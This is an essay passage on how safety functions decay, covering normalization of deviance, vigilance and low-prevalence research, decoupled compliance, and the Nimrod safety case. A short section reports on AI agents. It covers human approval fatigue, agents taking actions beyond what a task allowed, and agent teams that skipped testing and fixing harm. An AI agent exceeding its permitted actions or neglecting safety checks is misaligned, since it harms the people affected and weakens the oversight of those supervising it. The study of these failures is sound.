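The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) compared how NASA had handled the foam and the O-rings. It found that some foam may have come off on every mission. Foam from the left bipod ramp, a part of the tank near where it joined the shuttle, had come off on about 10% of the flights with usable images. At that rate, it would come off only about ten times in 100 flights. Even if all ten of those flights ended safely, the chance of disaster each time could still be as high as one in four.

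In both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, a part behaved in a way its designers had not intended, managers accepted the problem after earlier flights survived it, and launches continued. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had tolerated foam damage without enough engineering justification and that safety staff had failed to speak up. The reforms after Challenger, including a new safety office that reported to the agency's head, had not prevented these failures.

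But the Columbia investigation is not a fully independent test of Vaughan's theory. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compared the two accidents. She knew both cases well, but she was applying her own theory. The wider Columbia Accident Investigation Board did reach a compatible conclusion, that the accident was a product of the shuttle program's history and management rather than a random event. The record of foam losses is also evidence that doesn't depend on her interpretation.

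### Why near misses can feel like successes

Experiments can test part of the theory without starting from a disaster. In 2008 Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager after a space mission. The mission succeeded in some versions, failed in others, and avoided failure only by luck in the rest. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both better than the one whose mission failed.

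Dillon and Tinsley asked people to make decisions for a simulated Mars rover. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier danger unharmed were more willing to take a risk with it and felt that the risk was lower. Dillon and Tinsley distinguished this feeling from the statistical risk, because a person can know the odds and still feel safer after escaping harm.

Feeling safer after a near miss is partly reasonable if nobody knows how dangerous such events are. Suppose the review team's manager expects one near miss every ten years and thinks each has either a 10% or a 50% chance of ending in harm. If both figures seem equally likely, the average chance is 30%, which gives an expected 0.03 accidents a year. Three near misses then occur in two years, and none causes harm. The manager should lean toward the lower figure, which reduces the estimated chance of harm from the next near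 miss to about 16%.

But near misses are now happening 1.5 times a year instead of 0.1 times. If the manager treats the new rate as accurate, the expected number of accidents rises to about 0.24 a year, eight times the earlier estimate. A manager who notices only that all three near misses ended well will become more confident, when the number of near misses should have caused alarm.

Near misses can also make people more cautious. In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin asked people to make decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions when a near miss seemed like a disaster that had not happened, but took more precautions when it seemed like one that had almost happened. The effect appeared among people with varying experience with the hazards.

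These experiments support the claim that surviving a danger can make people less careful, and they show that how the event is described matters. They fall far short of showing that a whole organization will loosen its standards over several years. Participants made a few choices on paper, without colleagues who could object or a budget that rewarded them for going ahead. In a real organization, budget pressure could strengthen the effect, but an experienced engineer could stop it by explaining how close the disaster had been.

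### Learning and forgetting

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) found that pharmaceutical companies paid more attention to safety after serious errors, then less as they turned to other goals. Their attention rose and fell rather than declining steadily, and an organization that follows this pattern may have to learn the same lesson more than once.

Madsen and Desai's study of rocket launches, described earlier, found that knowledge from failures faded more slowly than knowledge from successes. This is compatible with the drug companies' forgetting, because even a lesson that fades slowly can be lost if enough time passes without another failure. Both studies follow organizations through good and bad periods, so they avoid the problem of working backwards from one famous accident. But researchers can't randomly assign failures to companies, and a company may change its behavior after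 a serious error because of new regulation, lawsuits or new managers.

The confidence-trap simulation treats such knowledge much as Rahmandad and his colleagues treated a company's capability, which wears away unless something renews it. Here the failures themselves renew it:

dU/dt = F × L − U/T

If failures continue at a steady rate, an organization's understanding of common failures settles at the product of how often they happen, how much people learn from each one, and the average time before that knowledge is lost as people leave, forget or face new conditions. An organization with a tenth as many failures therefore ends up with a tenth of the understanding, unless people learn in other ways.

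This equation is probably too pessimistic for organizations that build what they have learned into equipment. A valve that prevents an overflow keeps working after the engineer who chose it retires. But a later manager who doesn't know why the valve is there may decide it is an unnecessary expense.

### Is drift visible only afterwards?

Much of the evidence for drift comes from organizations that had disasters. This makes it hard to know whether drift caused the disasters or is just common. Suppose nine in ten companies have relaxed some safety rule in the past five years. Even if this had no effect on accidents, investigators would find a relaxed rule at nine in ten of the companies that had an accident. To learn whether relaxing rules matters, they would also need to look at companies without accidents.

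Rasmussen's own observations strengthen this objection. He noted that people almost never follow rules to the letter, and that public employees can stage a kind of strike by doing so. Researchers had repeatedly found operators modifying instructions, even in nuclear power plants. It is therefore easy, after an accident, to find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice, even though the violation may have had little to do with the accident.

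Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, which discusses drift in health care, notes that investigators always seem to find early warning signs after a major accident. By then, they know which of the organization's many problems led to disaster. Dekker agrees and thinks this helps explain drift, because the people involved see each change as ordinary work. But if neither staff nor regulators can recognize drift at the time, the concept may be more useful for explaining disasters than for preventing them.

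The loosening of standards before the Challenger accident was visible without hindsight. Ray objected to the joint more than eight years before the accident, and Thiokol's engineers argued against the launch the night before. The reviews recorded the change from "acceptable" to "within experience base" as it happened. But it was much harder to know in 1985 that this problem, among all the others on the Shuttle, would cause a disaster.

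The theory can also seem to fit any outcome. If an organization loosens its rules and has an accident, one can say it drifted into failure. If it has no accident, one can say it has not drifted far enough yet. If it becomes stricter, one can credit a safety campaign. *Going Solid*, which applies Rasmussen's model to patient safety, calls the model descriptive rather than normative. The model describes where pressures push an organization, not how close to the boundary it should operate.

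Some loosening is sensible. Alaska Airlines once checked its aircraft for wear every 2,500 hours, when the manufacturer recommended every 3,600. Extending the interval to 3,600 hours would have saved time and stayed within the recommendation. The airline's later extension to 5,000 hours exceeded it. A theory that treats every longer interval as a step toward disaster does not distinguish between these two changes.

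In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) called the main claims of newer safety theories, including Hollnagel's, untested and found no published evidence that the theories reduced accidents or injuries. He did not review the normalization of deviance, so his conclusions do not apply to it, but its supporters need to provide the same kind of evidence.

The theory predicts that people who get away with departing from a standard will be more likely to repeat or extend the departure, which researchers can test without waiting for a disaster. In the near-miss experiments, this prediction held in some circumstances and failed in others. The theory also predicts that organizations that extend such departures have more accidents, but this is harder to test. Even if drift raised the chance of a disaster tenfold, from one in 10,000 a year to one in 1,000, a researcher who followed 1,000 drifting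 companies for a year would expect only one disaster.

Supporters can also point to a systematic review of 33 studies, published by Sedlar and others in 2023 and cited by Barkett and his colleagues. It found consistent evidence of the normalization of deviance in every industry it covered: oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to NASA or to Vaughan's reading of its records.

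The number of studies is much weaker evidence of how often drift happens or how much danger it adds. If researchers mostly study accidents, or workplaces where they already suspect a problem, 33 studies can share the same bias. Barkett and his colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them well, and they likewise say these cases show how drift works, "not how often they end in failure".

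A stronger study would choose several hundred organizations before anyone knew which would have accidents. Researchers would record their safety rules and actual practices each year, including any changes that made either stricter, and then compare these records with later accidents. Accidents would still be too rare to give a quick answer about functions like the review team, so researchers would also need to measure how many problems each team could catch.

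## Attention when the problem almost never appears

A safety function can decay even when its rules, budget and staffing stay the same, because the people checking become less likely to notice a problem. Psychologists have found that people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch, and that they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The review team faces both conditions. If it reads 10,000 records a year and a serious problem arrives once in five years, only one record in 50,000 contains one.

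### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched, although they were well trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He built a test in which a hand moved around a blank clock face in regular steps, and observers had to report an occasional double step. Mackworth published his results in 1948. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council, reports that the observers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists now call this fall the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, accuracy usually stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes.

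Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research. Urging people to be especially attentive made no difference.

Researchers disagree about the cause, and much of the argument relies on signal detection theory. The theory assumes that observers report a signal when the evidence for it passes a threshold. They can miss more signals either because they become worse at telling signals from harmless events or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Two formulas separate these changes:

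d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of signals the observer reports, and F is the share of harmless events the observer reports. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the observer tells signals from harmless events, and c is the position of the threshold. An observer who reports 90% of signals and 10% of harmless events has a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of 0. If the same observer becomes more reluctant to report, these shares might fall to 70% and 2%. Misses would triple, but d′ would still be about 2.6.

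In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the vigilance decrement to a higher threshold, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A third possibility is that observers stop looking for a while, which would be hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes recent studies in which only higher thresholds and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decrement. But Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that the question remains open.

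The decrement does not appear in every task. In some experiments, people watched as many as 36 sources of signals for several hours with little or no decline, though they still missed many signals. European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images of cabin bags for only 20 minutes at a time, a limit that probably came from vigilance experiments. But *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a test in which 71 professional screeners searched images for an hour with no decline in sensitivity. This was true even of those who took no breaks, though they reported more distress.

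Buser and her colleagues then followed 22 screeners at an airport for four months, letting them work for up to an hour at a time. A computer projected fictional threats onto images of real bags, and the researchers measured the share that screeners detected. This share fell during a session only when screeners were inspecting many images per minute. But screeners could stop when they felt tired, so the results for the last part of the hour may come mostly from people who were still alert.

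### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like those baggage screeners see, and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did, a difference known as the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found a similar effect when 20 young adults looked for tools among pictures of other objects. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

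| Share of images with a target | Missed, Wolfe and colleagues | Missed, Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | Missed, Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | Not tested | 31% | 10% |
| 1% | 30% | Not tested | Not tested |

People may miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one. They may look straight at a gun and decide that it is a hairdryer. They may also stop searching too soon and never look at the gun. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found evidence for both explanations. When targets were rarer, people's decision threshold rose and they were quicker to answer that nothing was there, but their sensitivity did not change. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*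 also supports early stopping, because it found that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues against early stopping as the explanation for misses in moving displays.

Fleck and Mitroff proposed a simpler cause, that people had become so used to answering "no target" that they pressed the key before they could stop themselves, often knowing at once that they had made a mistake. When people in their experiment could use a key to correct their answers, rarity no longer had a statistically detectable effect. Correction may not work for every kind of target, because Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people frequently missed some rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Slowing people down did not solve the problem either, according to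 *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which lists seven remedies that Wolfe and his colleagues had tried by 2007.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the decision threshold rose substantially when targets were rare, but sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which may indicate publication bias, and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data. But the average rise in threshold was so large that unpublished results are unlikely to overturn the finding.

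A higher threshold can be sensible. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, an observer should report a target only when the evidence is at least β times as probable with a target present as without one:

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of images or records that contain a target. If both errors are equally bad, β is 1 when half the images contain a target and 99 when one in a hundred does. For the review team, the first term is about 50,000. If a false alarm wastes five minutes, a reviewer should keep β at 1 only if a missed problem is as bad as losing about two years of working time. Most serious accidents are much worse than that, so the reviewers should set β below 1. But if each false alarm delays a product launch by two weeks, some reluctance to raise one may be justified.

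### Do professionals miss rare targets too?

In Buser's study, 71 screeners reported a smaller share of the real threats, and raised fewer false alarms, when one in eight images contained a threat than when half did. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners also spotted a larger share of threats when threats were more common. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the size of the effect between professionals and beginners.

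The evidence from medical imaging is less clear. In a 2003 laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that the rarity of a disease had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected it. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that pace explains the difference, since people reading X-rays typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on each scan, while participants in their own study took less than three seconds per image.

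In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In a 2025 experiment on identifying abnormal blood cells, rarity raised both experts' and beginners' threshold for calling a cell abnormal when they got feedback, but had no significant effect without it. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even start counting a larger share of doubtful cases as targets when real ones become rare. Laboratory studies that give constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect in jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right.

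### Automation complacency and alarm fatigue

Checkers may also pay less attention because a tool usually does the job. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for poor monitoring of a normally reliable system. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. If software sorted the review team's records and the reviewers had other work to finish, they might stop looking at the records the software had cleared.

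A tool that raises too many alarms causes the opposite problem, alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded about 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from patient monitors in five intensive-care units, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. When real problems are rare, even an accurate tool can raise mostly false alarms. If a tool caught every serious problem in the review team's records but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, the team would get about 500 false alarms for each real problem.

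People who use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as editing files) face a similar stream of permission requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core weakness of this kind of oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals, the conditions in which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency.

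*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not give users enough information to judge the request. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often approval fails.

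*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had to decide on an agent's actions as it worked. They approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond what the task allowed, or 40%. Each person saw seven such actions, so rarity was not the main difficulty. The experiment does not show whether people would approve a larger share after months of harmless requests. A long run of approvals also does not show that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver may explain it.

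### Does a second checker help?

Two people should catch more problems than one, but most of that gain can disappear if each relaxes because the other is there, as in the earlier example of two departments. Both could also miss the same doubtful cases because problems are rare.

Laboratory results on having two people search the same images are mixed. Wolfe and his colleagues found that it did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, while Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips reported in 2021 that double reading reduced misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known targets among the images was no better than having two people screen the images.

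In hospitals, a second nurse often checks a drug before the first one gives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. When the rules required a double-check, a second nurse nearly always took part, but usually already knew the first nurse's answer. The researchers found no significant link between required checks and fewer errors. The nurses rarely checked independently, so this result does not mean that independent checks are useless.

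People tend to do less about a problem when others could also act, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in AI agents by comparing single agents with teams in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both goals.

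Teams generally built less safe programs than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. With two less capable models, the difference was about 1 and 5 points. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to fix any harm they found. Together, testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap.

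Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Having both a safety lead and a written safety specification raised it by 32. The lead had a duty to check the whole program and the power to fix it. Under peer review, agents could approve each part without anyone testing how the parts worked together.

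Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. In a second task, building a news recommender, differences in checking explained the safety gap less clearly. The researchers used an AI model to classify the agents' behavior, and that model had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence from the transcripts, but the outcome could still have influenced its classifications. The agents worked on single projects, so the results concern how teams divide responsibility rather than how attention decays over time.

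### From minutes to years

Both laboratory effects develop quickly, and neither predicts that a checker will get steadily worse for years. The vigilance decrement develops within a watch, and a break can reverse it. In Buser's laboratory study of the low-prevalence effect, screeners' thresholds changed between the first and second 20 minutes, then stayed about the same. A new reviewer who trained on frequent examples might therefore become less alert soon after starting the real job, then level off.

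The longer records from airports show no decline. Detection of projected threats rose during the four-month study, and at one airport it rose over four years. But screeners may have learned to recognize the projected images, so the increases do not show that they became better at finding real weapons.

Suppose the review team recognized 98% of problems in training, where half the records contained one. If rarity lowered their hit rate by as many standard deviations as it did in the 2005 experiment, they would recognize about 86% on the job. Even if the other steps stayed the same and nobody left the team or broke a rule, they would stop about 84% of problems instead of 95%, and a problem would get past them about every 31 years instead of every hundred.

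The actual loss could be smaller, because reviewers can take their time, reread a record and ask a colleague. It could also be larger, because most laboratory studies put targets in 2% to 5% of images, at least about a thousand times as often as problems appear in the team's records. Players of a phone game about airport security found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players had much less at stake than a professional reviewer, but even their rarest items were probably more common than the review team's problems.

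## How compliance and quality checks become box-ticking

A reviewer who no longer pays close attention can still sign every record on time. Signatures, training certificates and audit reports show that people completed a procedure, but people can keep completing it long after it stops catching problems. Sociologists proposed an explanation in the 1970s, and accident investigators have since described many cases.

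### Structures that outsiders expect

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organizations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because outsiders expect them to. These expectations come from laws, public opinion, the professions and the courts' idea of negligence. An organization that meets them gains trust and resources and is more likely to survive, whether or not the departments, policies and procedures achieve anything. For example, a company might set up a review team because regulators and customers think a responsible company has one.

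The formal structures that organizations are expected to have often fit daily work badly, because general rules don't suit every particular case. Strict enforcement and measurement would mostly expose this mismatch, so managers keep the formal structure for outsiders and let staff use their own judgment. Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling. Organizations also choose goals that are easy to meet. Hospitals, for example, count patients treated instead of patients cured. Inspection implies that someone may be incompetent or dishonest, so organizations keep it rare or ceremonial. Outside bodies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value.

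Meyer and Rowan expected this to happen most where results are hard to judge. A manufacturer whose customers can inspect its goods has to be efficient, while a school or a government office depends more on people's confidence in it. The review team is an extreme case because in most years it has no result anyone could inspect.

The theory does not require fraud. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff who believed in their organization often worked hard behind the scenes to make things run, but took no position on whether decoupling makes organizations less effective overall. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies. It found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice for different reasons, sometimes intentionally and sometimes without a plan.

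### Two kinds of decoupling

A check can lose its substance because practice departs from policy, or because people follow the policy faithfully but it does little for its intended purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that the second problem, a gap between means and ends, had become more common and more consequential.

Suppose the review team's policy is to read every record, but the team falls behind, reads only 70% of them, and signs them all. If the reviewers still recognize 98% of the problems they read about, and 99% of their objections halt the work, they stop about 68% of serious problems instead of 95%. Anyone who watched the reviewers for a day could discover this gap between policy and practice.

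Now suppose the reviewers read as carefully as ever and compare each record with a list of warning signs. The list is ten years old, and only 30% of today's serious problems show any of its signs. If the reviewers look for nothing else, the team stops about 29% of problems. Someone who watched them for a day would see only conscientious people following their instructions. This gap between means and ends does more damage than the unread records, and telling the reviewers to follow the policy more closely would not help.

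Rae and Alexander (2017) recount in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* that, before the Deepwater Horizon blow-out in 2010, a crew was standing by on the rig to run an extra test of the cement that sealed the well. Managers used a decision tree, drawn up in advance, to choose which tests to run. Following it, they sent the crew back to shore, but the tree was too general to take account of conditions at that well.

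Bromley and Powell expected organizations with a gap between means and ends to grow more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. The oil company BP, which owned the Deepwater Horizon's well, described a similar problem in 2008. According to Dekker and Pitzer, it warned that it had "too many risk processes" and that they had become too cumbersome to manage.

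### How a check turns into a record

A check can turn into paperwork through a series of reasonable requests. It is easy to see whether a reviewer filled in a form, but not whether she would have caught a problem that never arose. A manager who answers to a board or a regulator needs something to show them, so he asks for completed forms and then for a monthly count. Reviewers soon learn that if they write "odd, but probably harmless", someone calls to ask what they mean, while nobody calls about "no concerns". New recruits learn from colleagues who have already adapted, and they may come to think their job is just to fill in the form.

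Filling in the form also takes time. Suppose ten reviewers share 10,000 records a year. Each has 1,500 working hours for 1,000 records, or 90 minutes per record. If an auditor recommends better documentation three years in a row, and each improvement adds ten minutes of writing per record, the reviewers have 60 minutes left to read each one, a third less than before. They still clear every record, and the files are more detailed than ever. A manager who checks only the files, because they meet the standard and nobody has complained, will conclude that the team has improved.

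In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Andrew Rae and David Provan separated the two things such a manager confuses. Safety work is what people do in the name of safety, such as holding meetings, writing assessments and keeping records. The safety of work is how well the actual operations avoid harm. The extra half hour of writing is safety work, but in this example it reduces the safety of work. A form that reminded reviewers to check something they often forgot could increase it, so the amount of safety work is little guide to how safe the operations are.

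Researchers who study how companies manage working conditions have long seen this separation. Voxted, Kappel and Hasle note in *Lost in Translation* that such research generally points to decoupling, and that some of it describes safety management as a "sidecar" attached to the business.

### Auditing the system of control

Organizations often respond to doubts about a check by auditing it. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly examine an organization's system of control instead of the activity it is supposed to control. An auditor of the review team would look for a written procedure, completed training and signed records. The team could have all three and still stop only 29% of serious problems.

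Railway specialists made the same criticism after a train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) quotes a former railway inspector who told the public inquiry that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. The inspector thought some auditors lacked the skill to do more. Others believed they only had to confirm that a company was following its accepted safety plan, so they seldom asked whether the plan was any good.

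An audit can also look for the wrong thing. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for insulation in private homes, and four young installers died within about a year. At first, auditors inspected fewer than 1% of installations. They concentrated on financial fraud, which they could look for mostly in documents. Rae and Alexander found that this focus continued even after a new auditor began making more technical inspections.

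Power's criticism is easier to accept than to act on when serious problems are rare. Suppose the review team's auditor examines the activity itself by rereading 200 records chosen at random. Only one record in 50,000 contains a serious problem, so the chance that the sample includes one is 0.4%. Even if the team were bad at its job, the auditor would almost certainly find that it had missed nothing. Rereading might reveal sloppy work on minor matters, but for rare problems an auditor has good reason to examine the system of control. To learn whether that system could catch a serious problem, the auditor needs a test that a bad team would fail.

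### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people more confidence than its evidence about real problems can justify. They distinguish between making a system safer, finding out how safe it is, and showing other people that it is safe. One activity often has to serve both of the last two purposes. If customers and senior managers are waiting to be reassured, the people doing the work can forget that they might find a danger.

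A check is useless if a dangerous system is as likely to pass it as a safe one. Suppose that 99% of safe systems and 95% of dangerous ones pass a review. A manager who thought a system was equally likely to be safe or dangerous should be only 51% confident that it is safe after it passes. If he becomes 90% confident instead, the review has done harm, because he may now reject a warning he would otherwise have investigated.

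Boeing's 787 had several checks of this kind. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked 787, and nine days later another failed in flight. In both cases a short circuit in one cell had spread to the others. The battery maker, GS Yuasa, had scanned every battery for defects and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show the wrinkles and debris they were supposed to detect, so a battery with those defects was about as likely to pass as one without them.

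GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this one documented test that the damage would not spread. The test used a development version of the battery below its maximum operating temperature. Thales, which designed the larger electrical subsystem, relied on GS Yuasa's conclusion. Boeing relied on Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. All of these reviews rested on the same weak test, though each seemed to add support.

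In other cases a check revealed the problem and people explained it away. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to test the cement seal. The pressure rose again, a sign that the seal had failed. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" in the equipment, changed the test and decided that the well had passed. A better instrument would have helped with the 787's batteries, but the drilling crew already had the right reading and needed a definition of failure that they could not revise after seeing the result.

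A risk assessment can leave out risks that officials have already been told about. Before the Australian insulation program began, industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation and stressed that installers needed training. The officials then held risk workshops with outside consultants, but the final list of risks left out training and workplace safety. At the later inquiry, the consultants said they had only guided the process and that the officials were the experts on the risks. The officials said they had hired the consultants as experts. The minister had meanwhile heard that a "comprehensive risk assessment" was in place. Two of the four installers who died were electrocuted while fastening foil with metal staples.

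These cases share several conditions. People already believed the system was safe, they had little time or money to deal with bad news, and they counted an assessment as successful if it found nothing. But Rae and Alexander looked only at prominent failures, took the investigators' accounts at face value and did not compare them with projects that went well. They acknowledge that their signs of probative blindness are visible only in hindsight. One of their tests is whether an activity changed what decision makers believed, but a good inspection of a sound aircraft might not change that. They suggest studying everyday operations to see how often safety activities lead to a change in design or practice. A low figure would be a reason to investigate further, though it could also mean the designs were good.

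### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The danger came from the original design and from modifications made in about 1979 and 1989. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government and reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

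The Ministry of Defence had recently commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Work on this one ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The table summarizes how three organizations handled the safety case, based on the review's executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

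| Organization | Task | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Identify and assess the hazards | Left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" |
| The ministry's Nimrod project team | Manage and check BAE's work, then deal with the remaining hazards | Did not read BAE's reports carefully, and signed off the work |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Give independent advice | Signed off the work without reading any of the reports |

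BAE's analysts had listed the fire risk from the hot pipe as hazard H73, but they did not assess it properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer at the 2004 handover meetings how many hazards were unresolved. The project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

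Three organizations had approved the work. If each had independently caught 80% of the badly assessed hazards, fewer than one in 100 would have got past all three. If only the first had checked and the other two had signed on trust, one in five would have got through, and the last page would have carried the same three signatures.

Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as a formality, and the finished document seemed to confirm their assumption. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base might have challenged the safety case, since they knew the aircraft best. But Haddon-Cave recalled in his 2017 speech that none of them had helped to write it and very few knew that it existed.

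The ministry was also under heavy pressure to save money. The organization that supported the aircraft had a target to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave concluded that financial targets had displaced safety as a priority. He still singled out ten people for significant criticism. Rae and Alexander instead assume that people in such cases acted reasonably on what they believed, and ask why the safety work did not change their minds. That assumption suits the people who sincerely thought the Nimrod was safe, but not deliberate concealment. Even so, BAE's silence would probably have mattered less if the people who signed off its reports had read them.

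Haddon-Cave was certain that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. His conclusion is more convincing than most claims about what might have happened, because the hazard was already on the list and someone only had to follow it up. But it assumes that the ministry would have paid for a repair or restricted a heavily used aircraft during a war.

The failure to read the reports was a gap between policy and practice. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general also suffered from a gap between means and ends, because a team could meet every formal requirement and still produce a poor safety case. Consultants who might never have seen an aircraft assessed it as designed, ignoring decades of wear. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and sometimes made documents long to give them what he called a "thud factor" or to justify the bill.

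He recommended keeping safety cases but making them much shorter, writing them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The military's later manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, kept the old name, and its model safety case still aims to show that an aircraft is safe. But the manual also calls for a safety management system that is "functionally effective, rather than merely described on paper". For example, a unit has to show that its annual plan included enough training hours and that its crews actually flew them.

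### What good paperwork does

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and his own investigation depended on paperwork. Because BAE had recorded H73 as open, he could show that the danger was known, who had approved the work, and what they had not read. If the three organizations had settled everything in conversation, their failures would have been much harder to prove.

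Written records also preserve knowledge when people move on. The MOD (2007) guidance, issued the year after the crash, explains that safety cases help people recognize important safety information and keep it in a form others can trace. Alaska Airlines did not require such a record of the wear in its tail mechanisms.

Paperwork also lets people coordinate work that no one person can follow. An engineer who marks a hazard as open is asking someone else to deal with it, perhaps at another company and several years later. The Nimrod project team could have used BAE's list to see which hazards still needed attention.

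Unlike a safety case written for its "thud factor", the wear measurements that Alaska Airlines lacked would have been used by the next mechanic to decide whether to replace a part. A record that somebody needs for a decision is likely to stay accurate because its user will notice when it is wrong, a protection missing from records that people only file or count. The review team could test its own form by asking, for each box, who would do anything differently if the answer changed.

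### When a ritual becomes real

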